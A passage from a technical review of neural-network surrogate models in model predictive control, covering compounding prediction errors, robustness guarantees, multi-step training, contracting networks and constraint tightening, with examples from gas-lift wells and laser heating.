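Another way to remove the error is integral action, in which the controller keeps a running sum of the tracking error and adjusts the input until the sum stops changing. *An Offset-Free Nonlinear MPC scheme for systems learned by Neural NARX models* (Bonassi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tests it on a simulated water heater, with a network trained on data from the same simulator. The researchers compared it with their own implementation of a well-known controller that estimates a disturbance. Both tracked the target temperature until the water demand and inlet temperature changed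 after about 19 simulated hours. The disturbance-estimating controller then stopped tracking the target, while the one with integral action returned to zero error. This is a single comparison, and the researchers point out that the rival method depends heavily on the choice of disturbance model. Integral action also needs a small gain. In this heater, the linearised loop remained stable only for integrator gains below 0.251, and the researchers used 0.14.

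The error-correction filter that Jordanou and colleagues added to their controllers for simulated pump-lifted wells has the same purpose.

### When the measurement is itself an estimate

All of these corrections push the measured value towards the target. If the sensor in the example reads 0.1 too high, the plain controller settles at a true state of −0.12. Adding a disturbance estimate improves this only to −0.1, because it removes the model's contribution to the error but not the sensor's. The reading then equals the target, so the controller detects no error.

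Wells are exposed to this problem because the controller has to infer the masses of fluid in them, usually by running the model alongside the real well and correcting it with the available measurements. An error in the model then affects both the estimated starting state and the prediction.

Some controllers use networks with an internal memory. That memory doesn't correspond to any physical quantity that a sensor could measure, so an estimator has to reconstruct it. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) calls for research on the open problem of whether the estimate still converges, and whether the closed loop is still stable, when the network differs from the plant.

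A controller doesn't need a state estimator if the network's state consists only of past inputs and outputs, because it can read the starting state from its records. Bonassi and colleagues used such a network for the water heater, with five past samples of temperature and gas flow making up most of its input. Without an estimator to smooth the records, however, any noise in them goes straight into the prediction.

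### Plans that look better than they are

The discussion so far has assumed that the model's errors don't depend on what the controller does. But the optimiser compares many plans and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, which can be low because the plan is good or because the model underestimates its cost.

Suppose an optimiser compares 100 plans that would all cost the same on the real plant, using a model whose errors in predicting those costs are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will, on average, have a predicted cost about 2.5 below its true cost. The model is therefore badly biased on the plan that the controller uses, even though it is unbiased over all 100. The figure of 2.5 does not carry over to a real optimiser, which searches a continuous range of inputs by following slopes, but the chosen plan's cost will still tend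 to be underestimated. This is how the gas-network surrogate of Adebiyi and colleagues could pass its accuracy checks while most of the schedules chosen with it broke a pressure limit.

Feedback helps less with model errors that the optimiser exploits than with accumulated error. The next measurement shows that the plant did worse than predicted, but the optimiser then searches the same model again from the new state. A deterministic network makes the same overoptimistic predictions each time, so the search is likely to find them again. A disturbance estimate corrects the prediction for the input the controller has just applied, but it may be wrong for the other inputs the optimiser is considering.

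Wrong derivatives cause a related problem. The optimiser uses the model's slopes to decide how far to move a valve. If the model overstates the effect of the valve, the controller moves it too little, and feedback makes up the rest over the following steps. If the model understates the effect, the controller overshoots. Kuntz and Rawlings (2024), in *Beyond inherent robustness*, work out how much error is tolerable for a very simple plant, the equivalent of a storage tank:

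$$x_{k+1} = x_k + (1+\theta)\,u_k$$

The controller's model assumes $\theta = 0$. The controller plans two steps ahead, with inputs limited to between −1 and 1, and near the target its rule is $u = -0.6x$. Each step therefore multiplies the state by $1 - 0.6(1+\theta)$, and the state settles at the target when $\theta$ lies between −1 and 7/3. The input's real effect can then be anything from almost nothing to 3.3 times what the model assumes. Above that range the state oscillates around the target without settling, but the limits on the input keep it bounded. Below −1 the input works in the opposite direction to the one the model predicts, so the state keeps moving away from the target. The sign of a model's response therefore matters much more than its size. The riser network of Karacelik and Holden may have learned too little about its valve for even the sign to be guaranteed.

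### Two models with the same error and different results

These problems appear in a realistic simulation of laser heating. In laser powder bed fusion, a form of 3D printing, a laser moves across metal powder and melts it. Heat builds up where the laser turns back over metal it has just heated. *Model predictive control for laser thermal processing* (Halilovic, Zhang and Tartakovsky, 2026) describes a controller that adjusts the laser's power along a fixed path to keep the peak surface temperature of a steel plate between 760 and 800 kelvin. The controlled system was a detailed simulation of heat conduction, which also produced the training data. The surrogate, a neural network, predicted the peak temperature for the next five steps at once, without feeding its predictions back as inputs.

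Two copies of this network were trained on 320 simulations each. One copy trained only on smooth paths, while 40% of the other's paths were random zigzags with sharp corners. The researchers then tested both on a diagonal path with sharp reversals that was in neither training set, driving the laser with random power. Measured by typical error, the two performed nearly the same, with 13.0 kelvin for the smooth-path network and 14.2 for the corner-trained one.

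In closed loop with the smooth-path network, the temperature at one reversal went 51 kelvin over the limit and stayed above it for 22 control steps. With the corner-trained network, the worst excess was 1.4 kelvin, for a single step. At the reversal, the smooth-path network had predicted a temperature up to 91 kelvin too low, so the optimiser's plan appeared to respect the limit and the optimiser did not cut the power in time. Halilovic and colleagues explain that the random tests missed this because a laser driven at random power rarely reaches a sharp corner while the plate is already close to the limit. A controller that holds the plate in its working range is in that situation whenever the path turns back.

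The controller had feedback throughout this failure. A simulated thermal camera gave it the true temperature, without noise, before every step, and the network did not feed its own predictions into later ones. The 91-kelvin error was therefore a one-step error from a correct starting state, which feedback does not remove. Feedback ended the violation only after 22 steps.

Training on corners made the network less accurate on easy paths, because the same number of simulations was spread over more kinds of path. On a familiar path where the smooth-path network had kept within the limit, the corner-trained network exceeded it by 5.8 kelvin for one step.

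Halilovic and colleagues also compared the network's slopes with those of the simulated plant at points along a spiral path. The sign was right at every point. A typical slope was about 7 kelvin per watt, and the network's value was off by 2.8 on average, or 40%. They consider this good enough because the solver adjusts the length of its steps and tolerates errors in the size of a slope. The search can therefore still succeed, but the solver checks its steps against the network's predictions, so it finds the best plan for the network, and the real temperature may respond 40% more or less than planned. If the network predicts a slope of 7 kelvin per watt and the true slope is 4.2, a power cut meant to lower the temperature by 14 kelvin would lower it by about 8. Feedback can make up the difference over the next few steps, as in the storage-tank example, but that is too slow if the limit is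 only one step away.

For comparison, the study includes a network that predicts one step and feeds its output back. Its error on recorded paths grew from 29 kelvin at the first step to 80 at the fifth, while the error of the network that predicts all five steps at once stayed near 15. Compounding explains only part of that gap, since the chained network already did worse at the first step. It could not use the temperatures ahead of the laser, because a rollout that predicts only the peak temperature does not supply them. In closed loop, the chained network never let the plate exceed 800 kelvin on any of the three test paths. But even with feedback, it systematically predicted temperatures that were too high, so the controller used too little power, and on the diagonal path the plate was below the lower temperature limit 64% of the time.

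The results also depend on pausing the simulated laser while the controller computes. Each optimisation took 41 milliseconds on average, but the control interval was 0.125 milliseconds, so a real laser would run for about 330 control intervals before the controller responded to a measurement.

### When small mismatch is guaranteed to be harmless

Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, points out that every control system fails under a large enough disturbance, but that one which cannot tolerate small disturbances is useless in practice. The property that control theorists want is called input-to-state stability. It requires that, for any starting state $x_0$ and any sequence of disturbances $w$,

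$$|x_k| \le \beta(|x_0|, k) + \sigma\big(\max_j |w_j|\big)$$

The first term is the effect of the starting state and fades to zero with time. The second depends on the largest disturbance so far and is zero when there are no disturbances. A controller with this property brings the system within some distance of its target, and that distance gets smaller as the mismatch does. The 0.11 offset in the example is such a distance.

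MPC that is stable with a perfect model can lose that stability under arbitrarily small disturbances. Grimm, Tuna and colleagues (2004) constructed such controllers in *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust*. They explain the failure using the optimal cost, which is the lowest total cost the controller can plan for from each state. In a stable controller this cost falls at every step. If it varies continuously with the state, a small disturbance raises it only slightly, and the next step more than makes up for the rise. But if it jumps at some boundary, a tiny disturbance that pushes the state across the boundary can raise the cost by as much as the last step lowered it, and this can happen at every step. Grimm, Messina and colleagues (2003), in *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control*, trace such failures to two design choices, limiting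 the state and combining a short horizon with a requirement that the plan end in a particular place.

Later results are more reassuring. Rawlings presents a proof that MPC tolerates small disturbances even if the optimal cost jumps, provided that the plan must end in a suitably chosen region around the target and the only other limits are on the inputs. The second condition excludes many industrial controllers. Kuntz and Rawlings leave out hard limits on the state because a controller that ignores the mismatch is not guaranteed to always find a plan that satisfies them. The gas-lift controller has such limits, so these proofs do not cover it as it stands.

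Kuntz and Rawlings prove exact convergence to the target under the further conditions that the costs are quadratic, the dynamics are differentiable, and the target remains a steady state of the plant despite the model mismatch. The last condition holds for a storage tank with an uncertain valve, because the level stays constant when the valve is closed. It fails for most pressure targets in a well, where the valve openings that hold the pressure steady depend on properties the model may have slightly wrong. The disturbance estimate in offset-free MPC can restore the condition by recalculating the steady state as the plant runs.

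Two results from 2026 deal specifically with surrogates. Bold, Schimperna and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential stability of data-driven nonlinear MPC based on input/output models*, cover models that use only past inputs and outputs. Their theorem has these assumptions:

- The surrogate's one-step error is at most proportional to the distance of the state and input from the target, so the surrogate is exact at the target.
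- The plant and the surrogate both have finite amplification factors.
- Some sequence of allowed inputs brings the plant to the target quickly enough for the total cost to stay proportional to the squared starting distance.
- The horizon is long enough.
- The plant stays within the region where the error limit holds, whatever inputs the controller applies.

If all of this is true and the error is small enough, the plant converges to the target exponentially fast. The theorem guarantees that a small enough error exists but gives no figure for it.

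They tested the idea on a simulated pair of connected water tanks, with surrogates fitted to 100, 500 and 2,500 data points. More data gave faster convergence, though never as fast as with the exact model. The proof requires a certain quantity to fall at every step. It did so with 500 and 2,500 points, but sometimes rose with 100. The surrogates were kernel interpolations, which pass exactly through every data point, and they placed one point at the target to satisfy the first assumption. An ordinary neural network does not pass exactly through its training data, so a controller using one would need some extra correction at the target. The theorem also assumes noise-free measurements.

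Moldenhauer and colleagues make similar assumptions and do give a figure, for a simulated pendulum that the controller balances upright. The plant is a near-exact solution of the pendulum's equations, and the model solves the same equations more coarsely, in single steps of 0.1 seconds. The model's one-step error is at most 1.5 millionths of the combined size of the state and input. For this error, the theorem guarantees stability at every horizon of 45 steps or more, whereas an earlier result covered only a narrow range. They also found that weighting each step 5% less than the one before increased the tolerable mismatch for long horizons.

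Without that discount, the paper's formulas put the largest tolerable mismatch for very long horizons at roughly 7 millionths. The single-state plant at the start of this section converged with a model error of up to 10%. These are different plants, but a gap of four orders of magnitude suggests that the theorem's limit is much stricter than necessary, and Moldenhauer and colleagues say that their bounds may still be fairly conservative. A neural surrogate with a one-step error of 0.1% would exceed the limit for this pendulum by a factor of more than a hundred. A controller using it might well balance the pendulum anyway, but the engineer would have to test it to find out.

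## Can a model be trained or built so that its errors do not compound?

Sensor feedback corrects an accumulated error only after the controller has acted on the plan that contained it, so improving the plan requires a more accurate rollout. Researchers have tried training on whole rollouts, predicting every step directly from the measured state, adding a second network to correct the first, and restricting the network so that it cannot amplify differences between states. The right method for a well depends mostly on what its sensors measure and whether the well is stable.

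### Training on rollouts

Single-step training minimises the average of $\lVert F(x_k,u_k)-x_{k+1}\rVert^2$ over recorded pairs of states. A multi-step loss starts from a recorded state, runs the network on its own output for $H$ steps and compares the whole rollout with the record:

$$\mathcal L_H = \underset{\text{starts}}{\text{mean}}\;\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}\lVert \hat x_i - x_i\rVert^2, \qquad \hat x_0 = x_0, \quad \hat x_i = F(\hat x_{i-1}, u_{i-1})$$

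Training on multi-step predictions leaves the network a one-step predictor with the same number of weights, but changes which errors are penalised. A tiny error that always has the same sign hardly matters over one step but can dominate after twenty. The network is also trained to predict from its own wrong states. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2005 paper on modelling helicopters among the early uses of this method.

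Training a network on its own rollouts is difficult because the gradient can become very small or very large. Training adjusts each weight according to how much the loss changes with it, and a rollout of $H$ steps applies each weight $H$ times. In a network with a single weight, $F(x) = ax$, the prediction after $k$ steps is $a^k x_0$, which changes with $a$ at the rate $k a^{k-1} x_0$. After fifty steps, that rate is $0.29\,x_0$ at $a = 0.9$, $50\,x_0$ at $a = 1$ and about $5{,}300\,x_0$ at $a = 1.1$. An adjustment to $a$ that is reasonable at 0.9 would ruin the predictions at 1.1. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) reports the same effect in simulations of rigid bodies, where the variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the length of the rollout.

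Longer rollouts also take more computing time, which grows in proportion to $H$, and more memory, because the training software has to store every intermediate result to work backwards through the chain. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) describes these demands as often prohibitive for the largest recent surrogates. They should matter much less for a well network with a few layers of 30 neurons, where the size of the gradients is the more likely obstacle.

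One way to make training on long rollouts easier is to cut the recorded data into short pieces and start a new rollout in each. *On the smoothness of nonlinear system identification* (2019) uses this method, called multiple shooting, and shows that shorter simulations make the loss smoother because the predicted trajectory has less time to diverge. Another way is to begin with short rollouts and lengthen them as the network improves. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) describes such a schedule as necessary when the final rollouts are long, since an untrained network's predictions may blow up even in the forward calculation.

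### A lower rollout error can mean worse control

Lutter and colleagues tested training rollouts of different lengths on five simulated robots: a pole on a cart, a finger that spins an object, a ball-in-cup toy, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. Their predictive controller planned 19 to 125 steps ahead, depending on the robot, but training on rollouts of only three to five steps gave the best control. The improvement over single-step training was large for the finger and the ball, and small for the cart and the walker. No network was good enough to control the humanoid.

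When Lutter and colleagues lengthened the training rollouts further, the prediction error over half a second kept falling, yet control of the finger and the ball got worse. For the ball, a model with a coarse time step had an error ten times higher than models with finer steps, but it was the only one with which the controller did well. They explain that the model only has to rule out the ball passing through the cup, not predict exactly how it bounces. Some plans did send the ball through the bottom of the cup, although the same kind of network reproduced collisions between the ball and the cup on recorded movements.

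They conclude that neither single-step nor multi-step error is a good guide to planning performance. Within one training run, the error fell as control improved, so it can still be used to track training progress. It does not work for choosing between two finished networks, as happened with the two laser-heating networks of Halilovic and colleagues. Fifty-step rollout error is a better test for choosing a well model than one-step error, but it still does not test the model on the plans the optimiser will choose.

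Adding random noise to the network's inputs during training also prepares it for wrong states, and takes less computation. The network learns to predict the true next state from a slightly wrong one. In the same experiments, noise greatly helped networks that predicted a probability distribution and were trained on single steps. Networks trained with a multi-step loss did well without it. Too much noise made control much worse.

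### Predicting every step from the measured state

A direct multi-step predictor never receives its own output. It consists of a separate function for each step of the horizon,

$$\hat x_h = F_h(x_0, u_0, \dots, u_{h-1}), \qquad h = 1, \dots, H$$

and every function starts from the measured state. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, proposed this design a year after the paper on amplification factors by three of the same researchers. They bounded the error in the total predicted reward over $H$ steps. If every function has the same error $\varepsilon$, the bound is proportional to $(H-1)\,\varepsilon$ for the direct predictor and to $\tfrac12 H(H-1)\,\varepsilon$ for a rollout, which is what the earlier recursion gives at $L = 1$. For fifty steps the two factors are 49 and 1,225.

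Assuming equal errors favors the direct predictor, because predicting fifty minutes ahead is harder than predicting one. Asadi and colleagues add a term for this difficulty that grows with the square of the horizon for both designs, but they expect it to be the smaller term. In three standard simulated control tasks, with predictions of up to eight steps, the direct predictor matched or beat the one-step model. Training it took $H$ times as much computation, but the total running time less than doubled.

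The number of coefficients matters more when data are scarce. A linear one-step model of the gas-lift well, with three states and two valves, would have $3 \times 5 = 15$ coefficients. An unstructured direct predictor for fifty steps, with 150 outputs and 103 inputs, would have 15,450. Many of these represent physically impossible effects, such as the valve opening at minute 40 changing the masses at minute 3. If the valve movements in the training data are random, training drives such coefficients towards zero. In operating records, however, later valve movements are often reactions to earlier states, so the model could learn the reaction as if it were a cause. Designers can prevent this by giving each $F_h$ only the inputs up to its own step, as in the formula above.

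A predictor with a lower average error can also have a higher maximum error. *Deep Learning Model Predictive Control for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2025) compares direct and recursive predictors on recordings of patients' brain activity. The direct predictor had the lowest average error at every step from one to five, but from the third step on the recursive predictor had the lower maximum error and smoother predictions. Brain signals are very unlike well pressures, but maximum error matters for wells too, because one large prediction error can lead the controller to break a pressure limit even when the average error is low.

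### Three ways of learning from the same data

The comparison by Somalwar and colleagues, outlined earlier, shows when direct prediction justifies its extra coefficients. They compared a one-step model fitted on single steps, the same model fitted with a multi-step loss, and a direct predictor. All three were linear and used only the latest measurement. The plant was linear and stable, with random inputs and Gaussian disturbances.

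Future disturbances cause part of the prediction error, and no model can remove that part. The rest comes from imperfectly estimated coefficients. When the sensors measure the full state, this second part shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ data points, whichever predictor is used. Somalwar and colleagues prove that the constant of proportionality in this case is lowest for the single-step fit, higher for the multi-step loss and highest for the direct predictor.

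The proof uses the Cramér-Rao bound, which is the lowest variance an unbiased estimate can have. With Gaussian disturbances, a single-step fit reaches this bound as the data accumulate. A multi-step loss estimates the same coefficients from targets that already contain disturbances from several steps, so it cannot do better. The direct predictor must learn the effects of one, two and three steps as if they were unrelated, although in the plant each follows from the one before.

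A plant with one state and no input, $x_{k+1} = ax_k + w_k$, shows how much this matters. From their formulas, the avoidable squared error at step $k$, in units of the disturbance variance divided by $N$, is

$$k^2 a^{2(k-1)} \;\text{ for the rollout}, \qquad \sum_{m=0}^{k-1}(2m+1)\,a^{2m} \;\text{ for the direct predictor}$$

At the fifth step this gives:

| $a$ | Rollout of the one-step model | Direct predictor |
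|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 10.8 | 14.3 |
| 0.99 | 23.1 | 23.6 |

In a very stable plant, the decay that keeps errors from compounding also makes the rollout more accurate than the direct predictor. As $a$ approaches 1, the errors of the two predictors become equal. The gap also depends on the horizon. At $a = 0.97$, the direct predictor's error at step 50 is again about 3.6 times the rollout's. Simulations of a plant with two states, averaged over 2,500 data sets, confirmed the ranking of all three predictors.

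### When a sensor misses part of the state

The ranking reverses when the sensors miss part of the state. With unlimited data, the direct predictor is the best linear map from the measurement to the next $H$ measurements. Training with the multi-step loss gives the best map that a rolled-out one-step model can produce. Single-step training also gives a map of that kind, but one chosen for its accuracy over one step.

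The earlier example, with two poles of 0.9 and a noisy sensor on the first state only, shows the size of the effect. Suppose the sensor reads 10 units above average. The best forecast from that reading alone is 3.7 units above average after twenty steps and 0.3 after fifty. A direct predictor with enough data learns these values. The single-step model, with its pole of 0.99, predicts 8.0 units above average after twenty steps and 5.7 after fifty. At twenty steps, its mean squared error is slightly larger than that of always predicting the average.

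Somalwar and colleagues also used the predictors in a controller that planned over $H$ steps. With the full state measured, they prove that the control cost approaches its optimum faster with the single-step fit than with the multi-step loss, apart from a term that vanishes for long horizons. They tested direct prediction against the multi-step loss only in simulation, where the model trained on a multi-step loss unexpectedly predicted better than the direct predictor but controlled the plant worse. So even for a linear plant, ranking models by prediction error can give a different order from ranking them by control cost.

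The results with a hidden state were more serious, because some controllers destabilised a plant that was stable without any control. The controllers planned twenty steps ahead. With poles of 0.6 and 0.75, the single-step model gave an unstable closed loop when data were scarce. When both poles were 0.75, only the direct predictor gave a stable one. However, the other two controllers each computed their input from the latest noisy reading, without the state estimator that an industrial controller would normally have.

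### Which case is a well?

The gas-lift study by Kittelsen and colleagues treats the three masses as measured, so its network falls in the first, fully observed case, where single-step training is the efficient choice. Gauges in a real well measure pressures, but the well model computes every pressure from the masses and valve openings. Three suitably placed gauges, for example on the annulus, at the wellhead and at the bottom of the well, should therefore give enough equations to recover the three masses. A well with all three gauges is probably close to the fully observed case, apart from noise.

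If a well has no working gauge at the bottom, a model that uses only the latest readings is probably in the second case. The engineer could then either use a direct predictor or give the one-step model a window of past readings or an estimate of the masses. With a long enough window, one-step training should become efficient again. The pump and riser studies both used windows and trained over several steps, but neither tested which of the two helped.

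None of the well studies compares the three predictors, so all of this is inferred from linear theory. A real well also differs from that theory because its dynamics are nonlinear, the reservoir pressure declines, and the disturbances are unlikely to be Gaussian. No choice of window fixes these differences. The one nonlinear plant that Somalwar and colleagues tested is a special case, because adding a few extra quantities to its state makes its dynamics linear apart from the noise.

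### A second network that corrects the first

A rollout's error may be predictable. For example, if a surrogate always drifts upwards after a hundred days, a second network can learn the drift and subtract it. Guevara Urdaneta (2023), in *Machine Learning Strategies for Steam Injection Optimization in SAGD*, tested this on a simulated heavy-oil reservoir. In SAGD (steam-assisted gravity drainage), steam from one horizontal well heats the thick oil so that it drains into another well below.

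The first network predicts the next day's oil production from the last 40 days of production and steam injection. Its one-day-ahead predictions explained more than 94% of the variation in the test data. When its predictions were fed back as inputs over 250 days, the median R² in the first experiment was −0.21, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A network of the same design predicted water production with a median R² of 0.98 over the same 250 days. Water production largely follows the injected steam, and the network receives the true steam value every day. Oil production depended mostly on its own past values, which the network had to take from its own predictions.

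Guevara Urdaneta built the correction by rolling out the first network on the training runs, recording how far it strayed from the simulator, and training a second, larger network to predict that difference. The final forecast is the sum of the two outputs. She repeated the experiment with five random sets of steam schedules. For a single pair of wells, the correction raised the typical median R² from 0.64 to 0.95. Without the correction, using 500 simulated schedules instead of 100 did not improve the result (0.62). With nine pairs of wells, the correction improved R² in 43 of 45 cases, left it unchanged in one and lowered it from 0.91 to 0.50 in another.

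The method assumes that the error depends on the time since the start and on the inputs in a way that repeats from run to run. This was reasonable here because every run started from the same untouched reservoir and covered the same 250 days. A predictive controller, however, starts a new rollout from a different state every minute, so the second network would need training on rollouts from all those states, and it could still fail where the optimiser moves outside them. The accuracy figures also come from randomly generated steam schedules, not optimised ones.

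A controller can use live measurements to correct its predictions instead of assuming that errors repeat. *Data-Driven Multi-step Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Industrial Heavy Load Hydraulic Robot* (Ma and Zhou, 2024) combines a direct multi-step predictor, trained in advance, with a small second network that learns from the first one's errors while the machine runs. The first network's weights stay fixed, which limits the damage if the online learning goes wrong. Ma and Zhou tested the controller in simulation and on a real 22-ton hydraulic excavator, whose dynamics change when it picks up a load. This is one of the few tests on physical equipment, although an excavator arm responds much faster than a well.

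### Networks that cannot amplify

The amplification factor of an ordinary network is whatever training happens to produce. According to *Distributed Identification of Contracting and/or Monotone Network Dynamics* (2021), standard methods do not guarantee a stable model even when the plant that supplied the data is stable. Some designs therefore build stability into the network. The usual requirement is contraction. A model is contracting if, for any two starting states $a$ and $b$ and the same inputs, its trajectories satisfy

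$$\lVert x^a_t - x^b_t\rVert \le K\alpha^t\,\lVert a-b\rVert, \qquad K > 0,\; 0 \le \alpha < 1$$

The constant $K$ allows a difference to grow for a while, as in the example with two poles of 0.9, provided it eventually dies out. Contraction therefore limits the rollout error to at most $K\varepsilon/(1-\alpha)$ over any horizon, just as an amplification factor below 1 limits it in the network version of the earlier bound. Here too, $\varepsilon$ is the largest error at the states the plant visits, so the limit is only as reliable as the data from those states.

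Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, give a practical way to build such models. Their network is a linear system connected in feedback to a layer of neurons:

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Ew_t + b, \qquad w_t = \sigma(Cx_t + Du_t + Gw_t + d)$$

The neuron outputs $w_t$ appear on both sides of the second equation, so the network has to solve for them at each step. Earlier methods kept such models contracting by solving a constrained optimisation problem during training, which limited them to small networks. Revay and colleagues found a formula that turns any list of real numbers into the matrices of a contracting model, so ordinary gradient descent can change the numbers freely without producing an unstable network. The resulting class of models includes every stable linear system. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) describes an extension to continuous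 time, called NodeREN.

However, a contracting model cannot represent a plant that is not contracting, such as a well with casing heading. Two copies of such a well, with the same valve openings but at different points in the surge cycle, stay out of step indefinitely. A contracting model would make them converge and, with the valves held still, settle to a constant flow. Its rollouts would look smooth and stable but would wrongly show the surges dying out on their own.

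The effect on control depends on how heavily the controller penalises input. For the earlier plant, $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k$, the closest a contracting model can get is a coefficient just below 1, say 0.99. A controller that minimises the sum of $x^2 + u^2$ on this model multiplies the real state by 0.59 at each step, so feedback compensates for the model's error. If the penalty on the input is a hundred times larger, the controller barely acts, because the model predicts that the state will decay without much input, and the real state grows by 11% a step. With the true coefficient and the same penalty, the state would shrink by 18% a step.

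### Learning an unstable plant through its controller

An unstable plant can't run without a controller, so engineers have to collect training data while the controller is running. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes a problem with this data. If a noisy gauge reads too high and the controller responds by moving a valve, the valve movement is correlated with the noise. A model fitted by standard methods can then include an effect that the valve doesn't have.

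Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, use the known controller as part of the model. If the controller computes the input from the output by a rule $\mathbf K$, the model is

$$\hat{\mathbf y} = \hat{\mathbf S}\big(\hat{\mathbf u} - \mathbf K(\hat{\mathbf y})\big)$$

where $\hat{\mathbf S}$ is a trainable network that is always stable. For the plant with coefficient 1.2, suppose the data come from a controller that applies $u = -0.5y$ plus a test signal $r$. The stable part is then $y_{k+1} = 0.7y_k + r_k$, and putting $r_k = u_k + 0.5y_k$ back in recovers $y_{k+1} = 1.2y_k + u_k$. The model as a whole is unstable, as it should be, but it becomes stable whenever the same controller is attached. Meroi and colleagues prove that every plant the controller stabilises corresponds to exactly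 one such $\hat{\mathbf S}$. In their experiments, the method identified unstable plants on which models without the guarantee diverged.

If a predictive controller used this model to choose valve openings directly, errors would still compound within each plan, because the model amplifies differences just as the plant does. The rollout becomes stable if the optimiser instead chooses adjustments to the existing controller's signal, the $r$ of the example, and leaves that controller running. The Petrobras well cited by Karacelik and Holden was controlled similarly, with a linear predictive controller supervising simple feedback loops. Meroi and colleagues' guarantee would not automatically extend to such loops, because it requires the controller to be stable on its own. Integral action, which many industrial loops use to remove steady offsets, fails that condition because a constant tracking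 error makes its output grow without limit.

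## Can the controller allow for errors that remain?

Better training and network design reduce prediction error but do not eliminate it. If engineers know how large the remaining error can be, they can have the controller plan within stricter limits than the real ones, so that the plant stays within the real limits even when a prediction is wrong by that amount. Control engineers call this constraint tightening.

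### Margins that grow along the plan

Suppose a pressure must stay between 0 and 1 on a scaled axis, and the predictor's one-step error is at most 0.001. The error bound derived earlier gives the largest possible gap between predicted and true pressure at each step of the plan. The designer moves both limits inwards by that gap. If the optimiser keeps the predicted pressure within these tighter limits, the true pressure will stay between 0 and 1.

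With an amplification factor of 0.9, the margin grows to 0.01 by step 50, so the last prediction has to lie between 0.01 and 0.99. With a factor of 1, the margin reaches 0.05, which still leaves 90% of the range. With a factor of 1.1, it reaches 1.16, which is more than the whole range. In that case the margin passes 0.5 at step 42, and from then on no predicted pressure can satisfy both limits, so the optimiser finds no plan even if the well is running steadily in the middle of its range. With the same factor, a 25-step plan would need a margin of only 0.1, but the gas-lift controller needs its long horizon to keep the masses under control.

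The error that a stability proof allows can depend just as steeply on the horizon. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), the network approximates the controller instead of the plant, so its error reaches the plant through the input. The largest error that the proof allows is proportional to $1/L^{N-1}$ for a horizon of $N$ steps. At $L = 1.1$, it is about 107 times smaller for fifty steps than for one.

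### Counting on future measurements

A margin of 1.16 would be right for a plant that runs for fifty steps without feedback. A predictive controller measures the plant at every step, so a plan that leaves out the controller's own later corrections overstates the danger. Tube MPC includes those corrections in the prediction. The plan consists of predicted states $z_i$, planned inputs $v_i$ and a feedback rule:

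$$u_i = v_i + K(x_i - z_i)$$

The rule adjusts the input whenever the true state $x_i$ differs from the planned one. Suppose the plant is $x_{i+1} = 1.1x_i + u_i + w_i$, where $w_i$ is the one-step model error. The gap $e_i = x_i - z_i$ then follows

$$e_{i+1} = (1.1 + K)\,e_i + w_i$$

With $K = -0.2$, the effective amplification factor falls from 1.1 to 0.9 and the margin at step fifty falls from 1.16 to 0.01. The optimiser can find a plan again, although neither the plant nor the network has changed.

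| Feedback gain $K$ | Effective amplification factor | Margin at step 50 | Margin if the sensor is wrong by up to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.16 | 2.34 |
| −0.05 | 1.05 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.014 |

The last column includes a sensor error, which the feedback rule passes on to the plant. No choice of $K$ brings the margin in that column below 0.012. If the controller has to infer the masses in a well, the accuracy of that estimate may therefore matter more for the margins than the accuracy of the network.

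The true state can lie anywhere within the margin around the planned state, and the tube is this margin followed through time. The designer chooses the tube and the feedback rule together so that the tube contains every state the plant could reach. *Contraction-Based Model Predictive Control using Bilinear Koopman Realizations with Proportional Error Bounds* (2026) applies this method to a learned model.

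If the plan has the production choke fully open, the controller cannot open it further to correct an error. The designer therefore also tightens the input limits by the largest correction the rule could require. For $K = -0.2$, that is $0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.002$. When each plan starts from the latest measurement, $x_0$ equals $z_0$ and the correction to the first input is zero, so the valve receives the planned input. The rule is then useful only for setting realistic margins at the later steps.

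Finding a good rule is harder for a real machine than for a system with one state. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) describes a design for a two-wheeled balancing robot, which falls over without control. The design sets a shrinkage factor of 0.815 per step and uses an optimisation program to compute the feedback gain. Each margin is 0.815 times the previous one plus the one-step margin, so the margins level off at about 5.4 times the one-step margin, however long the plan is. A gas-lifted well would need a rule that makes differences shrink everywhere the plan may go, including the region where the well starts to surge.

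### Keeping the problem solvable

With hard limits, the optimiser may also find a plan now but none a minute later, which would leave the controller without an input to apply. A controller is recursively feasible if having a solution to its optimisation problem now guarantees one at the next step.

Margins that follow the error bound keep the old plan within the new limits at every step except the last. Suppose the plan keeps the pressure ten steps ahead at least 0.0065 inside the limit, which is the required margin at an amplification factor of 0.9. One step later, that moment is nine steps away and the required margin is 0.0061. The measured state may differ from the prediction by 0.001, but this difference shrinks over the nine remaining steps and moves the predicted pressure by at most $0.001 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.0004$. The margin has loosened by the same amount, so the old plan still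 satisfies the new limit. This works for any amplification factor, because the margins for steps $i$ and $i+1$ always differ by $\varepsilon L^i$.

The last step of the new plan needs a separate condition because the old plan has no input for it. The usual solution is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, a region where a simple feedback rule can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely despite the model error. The new plan is then the rest of the old one plus one input from that rule. The gas-lift controller weights its last five steps heavily, which makes its plans likely to end in such a region but does not guarantee it.

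### Smaller margins from direct predictors

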